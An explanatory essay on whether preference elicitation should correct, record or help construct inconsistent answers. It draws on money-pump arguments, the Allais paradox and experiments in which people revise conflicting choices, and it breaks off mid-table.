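# Should preference elicitation correct inconsistent answers or record them?

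## What does preference elicitation measure, and when are answers inconsistent?

Preference elicitation is any procedure that asks questions or offers choices to find out what someone prefers. Economists ask people what they would pay for cleaner air, doctors ask patients which treatment they would rather have, and online shops ask customers to compare products. The answers often conflict. Someone may prefer the sea to the mountains on page two of a questionnaire and reverse that preference on page nine, or may prefer job A to job B, B to C, and C to A.

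An inconsistency here means a conflict among one person's answers, or between those answers and a stated rule of rational choice. Some designers of elicitation procedures remove inconsistencies, and some record them. Others say the interview itself helps form the preference and should form it well.

A preference is somebody's comparison of alternatives, such as "I prefer tea to coffee." "Coffee is good" isn't a preference because it compares nothing, and "tea has less caffeine than coffee" isn't one because it is a matter of fact. The entry *Preferences* (2006) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two ways to interpret a person's answer to a question about her preferences. The answer may be a piece of behaviour, like anything else she does, or a report based on privileged access to her own mind. The difference matters when answers conflict, because a report can be false, while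 the most one can say against behaviour is that it is hard to predict.

### Question formats

An interviewer who wants to know how someone values two flats can ask the person to choose between them. With more flats, she can ask the person to rank them from best to worst or rate each from 0 to 10. In pricing, she asks for an amount of money, such as the highest rent the person would pay for each flat. In matching, the person adjusts one option until the two are equally good, for instance by naming the rent at which the smaller flat would be as attractive as the larger one.

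In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic likens choice to a pan balance, which shows which of two objects is heavier. He likens matching, in which he includes rating and pricing, to a sliding scale that weighs each object separately. Both instruments put the objects in the same order of weight. Theories of rational choice likewise assume that the order of a person's preferences should not depend on the method of asking or on how the interviewer describes the options.

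Tversky, Sattath and Slovic tested the assumption with a problem about two road-safety programmes. Programme X saved more lives than programme Y, but at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% of people took X. Other groups saw the same problem with one of its four figures missing, and filled in a value that would make the programmes equally attractive. The researchers inferred each person's choice from that value. For example, someone who thought X would have to cost less than its actual $55 million to be as good as Y would prefer Y at $55 million. Only 4% of these inferred choices were for X.

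Different people answered in the two formats, so the experiment doesn't show any individual giving conflicting answers. But if the groups were alike, at least 63% of people would have favored X in one format and Y in the other. The same gap between formats underlies preference reversal, in which someone chooses one option over another but puts a higher price on the option they rejected.

### The rules of rational choice

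A person's preference relation specifies, for any two options, whether she finds the first at least as good as the second. An axiom is a rule that a theory of rational choice requires these comparisons to obey.

Completeness is the axiom that, for any two options, a person prefers one of them or is indifferent. Having no view is different from being indifferent. Someone may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, and a format that forces a choice will hide that. According to *Decision Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, because they think rationality governs the judgements a person holds but does not require her to have a judgement about every pair of options. Some gaps in a person's preferences would close in only one way if she learned or reflected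 more, some could close in several ways, and some will not close at all.

Transitivity is the axiom that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A cycle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, violates it. Indifference can also be intransitive. If a thousand cups of coffee each contain one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, yet a person who dislikes sweet coffee prefers the first cup to the thousandth. This inconsistency comes from the limits of her sense of taste, and her preferences may be perfectly clear.

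Dominance is the rule that one should not choose an option when another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. It can represent a preference relation only if the relation is complete and transitive. For example, if someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no numbers can represent those preferences, because A's number would have to be larger than itself. For choices without risk, only the order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 3, 2, and 1 for three options represent the same preferences as 100, 7, and 2.

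Gambles need a further axiom, independence, under which a part shared by two gambles should not affect the choice between them. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988), illustrate this with two treatments for lung cancer. The choice can be pictured as an urn of 100 balls, each labeled with the patient's outcome under treatment A and her outcome under treatment B. The labels can be arranged so that 78 balls show the same outcome for both treatments. Those balls make no difference to the choice, so they can be removed.

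| What happens to the patient | A, all 100 balls | B, all 100 balls | A, remaining 22 | B, remaining 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies during treatment | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Dies later in the first year | 20 | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| Dies between years one and five | 32 | 53 | 0 | 21 |
| Lives five years or more | 38 | 26 | 12 | 0 |

By independence, whoever prefers A with 22 balls in the urn should prefer A with 100.

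According to expected utility theory, a rational person ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. If a gamble gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its expected utility is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … . For treatment A, that is 0.10 times the utility of dying during treatment, plus 0.20 times the utility of dying later in the first year, and so on down the column. Subtracting B's expected utility from A's cancels whatever the two treatments share, which is independence again. The sizes of the utilities now matter as well as their order. A theorem supports the theory by showing that anyone who can compare all her options, does so transitively and obeys a principle close to independence will behave as if she had calculated these averages.

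The axioms are useful to interviewers because they imply answers to questions that haven't been asked. Bell and colleagues take the 22 remaining balls and make A slightly worse and B slightly better, which produces a question a patient can think about. If you were certain to live more than one year but less than five, would you swap that for an even chance of dying in treatment or living beyond five years? A patient who says yes prefers A even after these changes, so by the axioms she should choose A in the original problem. She may still hesitate. Bell and colleagues imagine her asking whether, after drawing a ball for A, she would find out what B would have brought. If knowing that would hurt, something she cares about may be missing from the urn problem.

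### Six kinds of inconsistency

| Kind | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| Different answers to a repeated question | A man prefers the sea to the mountains on page two of a questionnaire and the mountains to the sea on page nine. |
| A cycle | A couple would rather see a film than a concert, rather go to a concert than out to dinner, and rather go out to dinner than see a film. |
| Choice of a dominated option | A shopper takes the phone contract that costs more and includes less data, with all else equal. |
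| Dependence on wording or question format | A cook buys mince with the label "90% lean" and refuses the same mince with the label "10% fat". |
| Violation of an axiom about risk | A woman prefers a sure weekend away to an 80% chance of a week away. When a raffle adds the same three-in-four chance of winning nothing to both, she switches to the week. |
| Plans that change with time | A student sets the alarm for six in order to run, and at six prefers to sleep. |

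Different answers to a repeated question may just be noise, meaning variation that does not depend systematically on the options or on how the interviewer asks the question. Noise can also produce a cycle. Someone who compares three options in pairs and picks from each pair by tossing a coin has a one in four chance of producing a cycle, so a single cycle is weak evidence of a lasting pattern in their preferences.

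Wording affects answers systematically, and the effect can be large. McNeil and colleagues, whose study Bell and colleagues report, gave the lung-cancer figures to 238 patients with other chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians, and asked them to imagine having the disease. Among those who saw how many patients survive to each point, 37% chose treatment B, compared with 61% among those who saw how many die. Nobody dies during treatment B, and this is easier to notice in a table of deaths. Each person in this comparison saw only one version, but if the groups were alike, at least 24 people in 100 would have changed their choice with the wording.

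A change of plans isn't always inconsistent, because people can reasonably change their minds when they learn something. *Dynamic Choice* (2007), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the problem cases as a series of choices that serves a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. One example is the student who sleeps in every morning instead of running, without having learned anything new about running.

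Some apparent conflicts come from how the researcher describes the options. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on preferences, a dinner guest named Erna turns down an apple, the last piece of fruit in the bowl. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. An irrelevant option seems to reverse her choice between an apple and nothing. But Erna is only being polite, and the conflict disappears once the researcher describes what she turned down as "the last piece of fruit" instead of "an apple". Before correcting an inconsistency, it is therefore worth checking that the person and the interviewer have the same options in mind.

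### One cycle and three interviewers

Nadia, an accountant, has job offers from a bank, a hospital and a university. The bank pays best and the university worst. The hospital has the most interesting work and the bank the dullest. The university is nearest to her home and the hospital furthest away. When an interviewer asks her to choose between two jobs at a time, she picks the one that is better on two of these three criteria. She therefore chooses the bank over the hospital, the hospital over the university, and the university over the bank. Bell and colleagues describe the same mechanism as a vote among three selves with different priorities.

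On the corrective view, elicitation should find inconsistencies and remove them. An interviewer who holds this view shows Nadia her three answers, points out the circle and asks which one she would take back. If she has already gone home, he may look for the ranking closest to her answers. But her three choices give him no basis for deciding which one to reverse. The hospital ranks first if he reverses her choice between bank and hospital, the university if he reverses hospital and university, and the bank if he reverses university and bank. The correction determines which job ranks first, so it should rest on further evidence about Nadia.

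Computer scientists often build the corrective view into their definitions. Brafman and Domshlak, in *Preference Handling*, define a preference relation as transitive, so Nadia's answers do not describe one. Viappiani, in *Preference Modeling and Preference Elicitation*, describes a common design for recommender programs. The designer assumes that the user has a hidden utility function. The program asks a question, updates its estimate of that function, repeats until the estimate is good enough, and then recommends the best item. If the program treats every answer as a firm constraint, Nadia's three answers rule out every possible utility function. A probabilistic program can allow for noise and continue, but it still looks for a ranking.

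On the descriptive view, elicitation should represent the answers people give, including inconsistent ones. An interviewer who holds this view records all three of Nadia's choices and might repeat the questions a week later to check whether the cycle was noise. If the cycle recurs, she looks for a rule that would produce it. One rule that fits is to take the job that is better on two counts. This would let her predict Nadia's choice between any two of these offers, but it picks no winner among all three.

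On the constructive view, people form many preferences during elicitation, so the procedure should help them do it well. Slovic opens with an old joke about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". An interviewer who agrees with the third umpire takes the circle in Nadia's answers as a sign that she has not yet decided how much pay an hour of travel is worth to her. He works through such trade-offs with her to arrive at a ranking.

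An analyst could also lead a client astray. Bell and colleagues describe a client who cannot choose between A and C. The analyst invents an option B such that the client comfortably prefers A to B and B to C, which by transitivity implies preferring A to C. But perhaps the analyst could also have invented an option D that the client likes less than C and more than A, which would imply the opposite. Bell and colleagues advise analysts to try to find such a D.

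One can hold parts of more than one view. Bell and colleagues want the client to revise intransitive answers until they are consistent, which is a corrective practice. They also call the idea that the utilities existed all along a "Platonic myth", and say that analyst and client build them gradually.

### What the answers are for

Much of the disagreement comes from people wanting to use the answers for different purposes. A recruiter at the bank who wants to predict whether Nadia would turn down the hospital needs her choice as she made it, because correcting it might remove the information he is looking for. A friend advising her has to help her settle on one job, and can question her directly.

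Some programs use people's answers to act on their behalf. Brafman and Domshlak write that some of these programs, such as an autonomous agent on Mars, must get their instructions in advance. A program that accepts job offers for Nadia has to pick one, and she may not be available to explain her answers. When answers are used to set policy, correcting them can also affect people who were never asked. In *contingent valuation* surveys, which Slovic discusses, people state what they would pay for a wetland or for cleaner water so that economists can put a value on protecting it. *Eliciting public values for complex policy decisions* describes two forums in which members of the West German public stated values for use in long-term energy policy.

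An older distinction in decision theory separates normative theory, which deals with how an ideally rational person would choose, from descriptive theory, which deals with how people do choose. Bell and colleagues added prescriptive analysis, which deals with how to help real people choose better, and they judge it by whether it does help. If people choose a dominated option, a descriptive theory has to explain the choice, a prescriptive analyst tries to prevent the mistake, and a normative theory that permits the choice is defective. The descriptive view of elicitation, unlike descriptive theory, is a recommendation about what to do with answers. An analyst can therefore accept the best descriptive theory of how patients choose and still correct a patient's answers.

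In this scheme, prediction falls under descriptive theory and advice under prescriptive analysis. Acting for someone and setting policy fit less well, because the prescriptive analyst has a client who can look at a cycle in their answers and decide what to change. A program choosing Nadia's job, or a ministry adding up a survey, often has only the answers.

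## Why would inconsistent preferences be a defect?

An interviewer who wants to change someone's answers needs a reason to think that something is wrong with those answers. The best-known reason is that inconsistent preferences can lose a person money. If she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a trader can charge her for a series of swaps that leaves her with what she had at the start. Philosophers call this a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses such pumps to defend the axioms of expected utility theory.

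It is 1955, and a candidate holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean could also offer an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time he gets a better title for slightly less money. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 gap in pay is large. The dean knows these preferences and charges $20 for every change of contract.

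| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, full professor | C, assistant professor | $20 |
| 2 | C, assistant professor | B, associate professor | $40 |
| 3 | B, associate professor | A, full professor | $60 |

The candidate has his first contract back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again. A broker could do the same with Nadia's three job offers, charging her a fee each time she switches from the bank to the university, then to the hospital, and then back to the bank.

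Few people will ever meet such a dean, but Gustafsson claims that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free, not that cyclic preferences usually do harm. If a set of preferences would lead someone to do that in even one possible situation, he counts the preferences as irrational in all situations, because being rational shouldn't depend on the luck of avoiding the dean.

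### What the pump takes for granted

Gustafsson's argument assumes that the candidate is willing to pay for each trade. He argues that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, so there must be a fee small enough that they would pay it. He also assumes that the preferences stay fixed from the first trade to the last. Both assumptions are reasonable for preferences, but they may fail for questionnaire answers, where a cycle may be only noise.

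The candidate also has to be short-sighted for the dean's scheme to work. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that he treats each trade as if it were the last. Suppose instead that he knows the whole scheme and, for simplicity, that only the third trade costs money. He can see that once he holds B, he will pay $20 to get A back. Accepting the second trade would therefore leave him with A minus $20, and he would rather keep C. So he makes the first trade, refuses the second and keeps C, which he prefers to A, without paying anything.

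Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard pump and replaces it with one that works on people who plan ahead. The candidate again starts with A and knows everything that will happen. The dean makes up to three offers and stops as soon as the candidate accepts one.

| Offer | If he accepts, he gets | If he refuses, he will end up with | So he |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minus $20 | B | accepts |
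| 2 | B | C | would accept |
| 3 | C | A | would accept |

The table is easiest to read from the bottom. At the third offer he would swap A for C. At the second he would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first he is choosing between A minus $20 and B, and he prefers A minus $20. In effect he pays the dean $20 to stop making offers, although he could have kept A for free by refusing all three. If small changes in price don't alter his preferences, a longer version of the scheme costs him over a million dollars.

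This kind of backward reasoning can be hard to justify when it requires a person to trust that he will choose sensibly even after he has made a mistake. Gustafsson designed the new pump to avoid this problem. By this reasoning, the candidate should take the first offer. Doing so ends the dealings, so he never has to predict how he would behave after a mistake.

The candidate could also protect herself by deciding at the start to refuse all three offers and then sticking to that plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson assumes that what it is rational to choose now depends only on the options still open, so earlier plans and refusals are irrelevant. Defenders of resolute choice reject that assumption and say that a sensible person can be bound by a plan that serves her well.

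The defence works, but it requires the candidate to act against one of his three preferences. When the third offer comes, he holds A and is offered C, which he prefers, and no further trade will follow. To carry out the plan, he must refuse C. Ceasing to act on a preference is close to giving it up, and an interviewer who had recorded "C over A" would also predict his behaviour wrongly.

He might instead say that "A minus $20 when I could have kept A" is a different outcome from "A minus $20" alone, and a worse one. This resembles the redescription that explained Erna's choice of fruit. Gustafsson replies that if any difference may count, no sequence of choices could be irrational, since someone could always describe the outcomes finely enough to excuse it. He would treat two outcomes as different only where it is rational to care about the difference. That seems right, but the dispute is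 then about which differences one may rationally care about, which the axioms do not settle.

### People who cannot compare

The money pumps so far require a definite preference at each step. Suppose a woman cannot compare two jobs, A and B. If she were indifferent between them, a $20 fee for taking A would make her prefer B. But since she can't compare them, she may still be unable to do so once the fee is added.

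A trader can then swap her A for B, and B for A minus $20, without offering her anything she likes less than what she holds. But she may stop at B, so the trader can't count on a profit. And Gustafsson thinks a careful person would refuse the first swap, because it could lead to something worse than A and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to A.

He then builds a pump that exploits this caution. The woman starts with A and gets up to four offers in turn: pay $20 and keep A, pay $40 and keep A, swap A for B, or swap A for B minus $20. If she refused the third offer, she might accept the fourth and end up with B minus $20, which is worse than B, so, being cautious, she would take the third. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between A minus $40 and B, and might choose either. To avoid the risk of paying $40, she pays $20 at the start.

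This pump is easier to escape than the candidate's. The woman can plan to refuse all four offers and carry out the plan without ever rejecting something she prefers. Gustafsson rules out such a plan with the same assumption about sunk costs. But the woman loses nothing by her own standards if she follows a plan when she has no preference. The money pump is therefore a better reason to question cyclic preferences than to demand an answer about the pyramids and the panda.

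On Gustafsson's reading, completeness is also a weaker requirement than it may seem. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. A person can therefore have complete preferences without having thought about most pairs of options, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums in advance.

### Do people lose money this way?

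In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) searched for evidence of real money pumps. None of the 107 articles they found on the subject showed anyone being continually exploited through intransitive choices among three or more options.

A trader can exploit a preference reversal with only two options. Suppose someone prefers lottery ticket A to ticket B, but values A at $3 and B at $5. The trader sells her B for $5, swaps it for A, and buys A back for $3. She has no tickets and is $2 poorer. Among 1,036 articles, Arkes and colleagues found four that tested whether reversals cost people money. In one of these, by Cherry and colleagues, people at first reversed their preferences 33% of the time. The rate halved after three rounds of such trading and was below 5% after the ninth. In another, by Chu and Chu, one group went from 55 reversals to 1 after three transactions.

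Arkes and colleagues argue that incoherence does little harm, since people soon learn to avoid the losses it causes. But this learning also gives some support to correcting inconsistent answers, because people changed their answers once they saw the losses. It is less clear how far this applies to an interview. Nobody exploits a patient who gives conflicting answers about lung-cancer treatments, so she doesn't get the same chance to learn, and she may make the real choice only once.

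Even without a trader to exploit them through a money pump, inconsistent people might lose small amounts in many decisions. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, looked for signs of this in household wealth. They ran an online experiment with a sample of Dutch adults and compared the consistency of each person's choices with their household's wealth.

Choi and colleagues' 2013 working paper describes an experiment in which 1,182 people each solved 25 problems. In each problem, a person divided points between two accounts, and the exchange rate between the accounts changed from problem to problem. The computer then picked one account at random, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, the researchers paid each person for one problem, at €0.25 a point.

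A made-up example shows how such choices can conflict. In one round, a person can have up to 100 points in a blue account or up to 50 in a red one, and each red point she gives up buys two blue points. She takes 20 blue and 40 red. In another round the rates are reversed, and she takes 40 blue and 20 red. But she could have had 40 blue and 30 red in the first round, which is 10 more red points than she took in the second, and 30 blue and 40 red in the second, which is 10 more blue points than she took in the first. If she prefers more points to fewer, no utility function fits both choices.

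The researchers scored each person by how far the budgets would have to shrink before all such conflicts disappeared. In this example they would have to shrink by 20%, which gives a score of 0.80. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. The average score was 0.881, equivalent to shrinking the budgets by about 12%. On average, people with more education or higher incomes scored better, and older people scored worse.

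In their main comparison of 517 households, Choi and colleagues studied the person who handled each household's finances. A consistency score one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between people) was associated with about 18% more wealth, after adjustment for income, education, occupation, age and family structure. Other versions of the analysis gave figures from 15% to 19%. Also adjusting for earlier income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and expected lifespan hardly changed the estimate.

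However, given the published standard error, the data are compatible with any figure from roughly 3% to 33%. The main analysis also leaves out households with negative wealth, where bad decisions could matter most. When the researchers used a method that could include these households, the link was statistically somewhat weaker.

The link between consistency and wealth is also a correlation. Managing more wealth may give people practice with this kind of problem, or some general ability may produce both consistent choices and savings. A three-question reasoning test also predicted wealth, and controlling for it somewhat reduced the estimated association between consistency and wealth. Even if the ability to choose consistently does make people richer, correcting their answers might not help them, because changing someone's 25 choices after the session doesn't change her habits.

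In *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) surveyed economists about PSA, a screening test for prostate cancer, and found no evidence linking inconsistent beliefs to inaccurate ones or to economic loss. Beliefs about a test differ from preferences between gambles, but the result is a reason not to assume that every kind of inconsistency is harmful.

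### Losing money without a trader

A more direct case comes from attitudes to risk that change from one decision to the next. Rabin and Bazerman (2019), in *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, discuss an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make two choices on the same sheet:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

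In the first choice, 84% took the sure gain, and in the second, 87% took the gamble. Together, those two options give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case, but only 3% of people chose them both. When Rabin and Weizsäcker later ran a version with smaller stakes and showed people the combined gambles, nobody chose the worse one.

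This is stronger evidence of a mistake than the dean's scheme, because it needs no trader or chain of predictions, and people reject the combined result themselves as soon as they see it. An interviewer can miss the problem because each answer looks reasonable by itself, and the conflict appears only when someone adds the answers up.

The same thing can happen when a person handles small risks differently from large ones. Rabin and Bazerman imagine an executive who first chooses between a sure profit of $70 million and an even chance of $64 million or $78 million. The risk looks small beside the profit, so she takes the gamble. In her next meeting she turns down an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $6 million, because a loss of $6 million sounds serious. Together, her two decisions give her an even chance of $64 million or $78 million. Reversing both would have given her an even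 chance of $64 million or $80 million.

They advise people to ignore risk in most decisions and take whatever pays best on average, because many small independent risks tend to even out. They make exceptions for losses that would change someone's life and for risks that could all go wrong together. They accept that a driver who would worry throughout her holiday may sensibly buy overpriced car-rental insurance. An interviewer who finds that a person avoids risk in one answer and seeks it in another should therefore ask whether worry explains the difference before treating it as a mistake.

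### An error like a contradiction

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage gave an argument that does not depend on anyone losing money. He wrote that noticing a cycle among three of his own preferences made him uncomfortable in much the same way as noticing a contradiction in his beliefs. He had no trouble reversing one of the three, and when he compared them side by side, he found that at least one was no longer a preference. On this account, violating an axiom is like making a mistake in a proof, which people will want to correct when someone points it out.

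Anyone who holds contradictory beliefs must be wrong about something, since the beliefs can't all be true. The comparison is weaker for preferences because a preference for tea over coffee is neither true nor false, so three preferences in a circle don't misdescribe the world. The comparison fits better if Nadia's answers report a settled ranking, since at least one of them must then be false. But someone who holds the constructive view doubts that she has such a ranking.

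Savage's argument also relies on what people do when they see the conflict. If they willingly revise their answers, the interviewer can justify the correction by their own judgement. But if someone understands the axiom, looks at her answers and stands by them, the interviewer has no further argument to draw from the comparison with logic. Savage revised one of his own choices between gambles devised by the economist Maurice Allais, but other people might not.

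### Advice needs a best option

A simpler objection to cycles is that they can leave an adviser unable to recommend one option over the others. The usual rule for choosing is to take an option only if no other available option is preferred to it. This rule permits none of Nadia's three jobs, since she prefers another job to each one. Gustafsson discusses a looser rule, which excludes an option only if some rival beats it and also beats everything that it beats. This would exclude the bank job minus a fee, since the bank job without the fee beats it and everything it beats. But it permits all three of the original jobs, so it doesn't help Nadia choose among them.

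Nadia has asked for a recommendation and her answers don't determine one, which is a problem whether or not she is irrational. This argument also justifies less correction than the money pump does. If a fourth employer made an offer that Nadia preferred to the other three, the adviser could recommend it without resolving the cycle. A decision aid needs consistent answers about the options that might come first, but conflicts among lower-ranked options may do no harm.

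### What consistency cannot settle

Even someone persuaded by all these arguments would not know which answer to change. The LessWrong writer niplav represents preferences as arrows between options and looks for the consistent ranking that changes the fewest arrows, but points out that several rankings may tie for the fewest changes, as Nadia's three possible rankings do.

The same gap appears in the experiment with the sure gain and the sure loss. Consistency rules out taking the sure gain together with the gamble on losses, but it allows the other three combinations. A cautious person could take both sure amounts, and someone who likes risk could take both gambles. Rabin and Bazerman's advice to ignore small risks goes beyond what consistency requires, so it needs a separate argument about how risks even out over a lifetime.

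A person can also make foolish choices with perfect consistency. In the Dutch experiment, someone who put every point into the blue account in all 25 rounds would get a perfect consistency score of 1. But in many rounds blue would be the more expensive account, and she could have had more points in red with the same chance of payment. Choi and colleagues therefore treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for good decisions. When they calculated a stricter score that also penalises this mistake, the average fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

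Arkes and colleagues give a much graver example. Someone who puts the chance that HIV causes AIDS at 1%, and the chance that it doesn't at 99%, has consistent beliefs. According to an estimate they cite, a similar belief within the South African government led to about 330,000 deaths by delaying treatment. Someone who put the same chances at 99.9% and 1% would be inconsistent but far closer to the truth. An interviewer who makes answers consistent removes one kind of fault, but may also make bad answers look trustworthy.

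### Consistency as one preference among others

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed treating consistency as one of the things people may want. Wanting consistent preferences is a preference about one's own preferences, or a *meta-preference*. Like any other preference, it can be strong or weak, and a person can hold it about some parts of her life and not others.

One reason for the proposal is that an interviewer can remove almost any conflict by redescribing the options, as with Erna's apple. A man who wants company on Friday and solitude on Sunday is consistent once the interviewer records the day or his mood. She therefore needs a way to decide which changes of mind to keep. Armstrong would look to the man's own view of them. He may be glad that his moods vary and not want a fixed level of sociability. But if he hates cancelling dinners at the last minute, she has a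 reason to treat that change as a mistake.

On this approach, an interviewer would weigh the person's wish for consistency against their attachment to each answer. Nadia might care a lot about consistency when managing her savings but hardly at all when picking films. If she would be sorry to give up any of her three answers about the jobs and doesn't mind that they form a circle, the interviewer has no strong reason to press her to change one until she needs to accept an offer.

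Gustafsson would object that rationality isn't optional for someone who doesn't care about consistency. She would still pay the dean for a contract that was already hers. Armstrong's approach can partly accommodate this objection, because she does care about the money. But then the reason to correct her preferences is only as strong as her expected loss, which may be very small if she is unlikely ever to meet the dean. The two positions differ most over a person who knows about the cycle, faces little risk from it and is content to keep it. Gustafsson would still call her preferences irrational, but under Armstrong's approach she could keep them.

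This approach requires the interviewer to find out how strongly someone wants to be consistent. That takes more questions, and the answers may depend on wording or mood as much as the answers about jobs did. For example, someone who has just lost $60 to a dean will probably rate consistency more highly than someone who has just changed her mind about a film.

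## Do people want their inconsistencies removed once they see them?

Savage expected people who notice a conflict among their preferences to correct it. Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have tested this by showing people their own conflicting choices and letting them choose again. Most of these experiments use gambles for money. The dispute that led to them began with two problems that Allais devised in 1952.

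### The Allais gambles

Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, gives the prizes in millions of French francs. A person chooses between A and B, and then between C and D:

- A: 100 million for certain
- B: a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing
- C: an 11% chance of 100 million and an 89% chance of nothing
- D: a 10% chance of 500 million and a 90% chance of nothing

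Allais claimed that very prudent people choose A and D. They might reject B because it risks a fortune that A guarantees. With either C or D they will probably win nothing, so they may accept a one-percentage-point lower chance of winning for a prize five times as large.

No utilities fit this pair of choices. Under expected utility theory, someone who chooses A over B must have

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0).

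Subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides leaves 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0). Choosing D over C requires

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100), which is the opposite.

A lottery with 100 numbered tickets shows which axiom the choices violate.

| Ticket drawn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
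| 2 to 11 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| 12 to 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

On tickets 12 to 100, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. Under the independence axiom, those tickets should not affect either choice. On the remaining tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

Mongin points out that the case against independence needs a further assumption, that people value B the same as a two-stage gamble with the same overall odds. This gamble gives an 89% chance of 100 million and an 11% chance of playing another lottery, which pays 500 million ten times out of eleven. People may be unable or unwilling to treat the two as equivalent, and someone who values them differently could choose A and D without violating independence.

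Savage himself made the conflicting choices when Allais gave him such problems around the time of a 1952 conference in Paris. He later pictured the gambles as a lottery with numbered tickets and found that he now preferred the gamble corresponding to C over the one corresponding to D. He wrote that in reversing his preference he had "corrected an error".

Allais thought there was no error to correct. According to Mongin, he meant the gambles as an argument about how a rational person may choose, although later economists mostly used them as evidence of how people do choose. Allais noted that some of the people who chose A and D knew probability theory, so he did not attribute their choices to ignorance. Mongin develops Allais's idea of an "experimental definition of rationality" into a proposal for experiments that first identify rational people by their considered judgements and then look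 at which rules they follow. If such people still choose A and D, their choice is evidence against independence as a requirement of rationality.

### Gilboa's test

In 2010 the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed a way to decide such disputes one person at a time, which Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. Someone explains the axiom to a person and shows her how her choices violate it. Her choices count as irrational by her own standards if she then changes them, and as rational for her if she understands the conflict and keeps them. The same pair of choices can therefore be irrational for Savage and rational for Allais.

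This standard suits an interviewer who wants to correct only what the person would correct. It wouldn't satisfy Gustafsson, who doesn't let the person's own verdict decide. It also counts someone as rational if she keeps her choices because she didn't understand the explanation, an odd consequence that Gilboa accepts.

In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people decision problems, discussed their inconsistent answers with them and let them change those answers. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, interpret early experiments like this one as showing that people found transitivity convincing and wanted to correct their violations of it. But the samples were small, money rarely depended on the answers, and the experimenter often guided the discussion. People may find it awkward to defend intransitive answers to an expert on decision theory.

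Slovic and Tversky tried a more balanced method in 1974. They gave 29 people a problem like Allais's, with hypothetical prizes. Those who violated independence then read an argument for obeying it, and those who obeyed it read an argument for Allais's choices. When people answered again, violating independence was still the most common pattern. For decades many researchers took this as a sign that such violations express real preferences, although a study of 29 people with hypothetical prizes is weak evidence.

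### Choosing the rule before the gamble

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, studied this question in a three-stage experiment with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, whose pay depended on their decisions.

In the first stage, people saw rules of choice as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unknown gambles. They could let a rule choose for them or choose for themselves. Suppose someone selected transitivity, and the experimenters later drew that decision for payment. They would ask her to choose between gambles A and B and between B and C. If she chose A over B and B over C, they would give her A rather than C without asking. Selecting a rule therefore meant giving up a choice between gambles she had not yet seen.

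People also saw six *control axioms*, each reversing one of the six real axioms. For example, the control for transitivity would give gamble C instead of A to someone who prefers A to B and B to C. If people selected rules only to please the experimenter or save effort, they should have selected the control axioms too. They selected the real axioms about 85% of the time and the control axioms about 10%.

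In the second stage, everyone chose among gambles in 33 problems. Nielsen and Rehbeck had taken the key problems from earlier studies that found many violations. People who had selected an axiom as a rule they wanted to follow were no more likely to follow it. They violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not selected it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the third stage, people saw each rule they had selected beside the choices that broke it, with a short explanation. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. In 47% of the 468 conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule, and in 13% they dropped the rule. They left 37% unresolved. In the remaining 3%, they changed their choices but either dropped the rule as well or still broke it.

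| Axiom | What it requires | Selected it | Of these, violated it | Changed gambles to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
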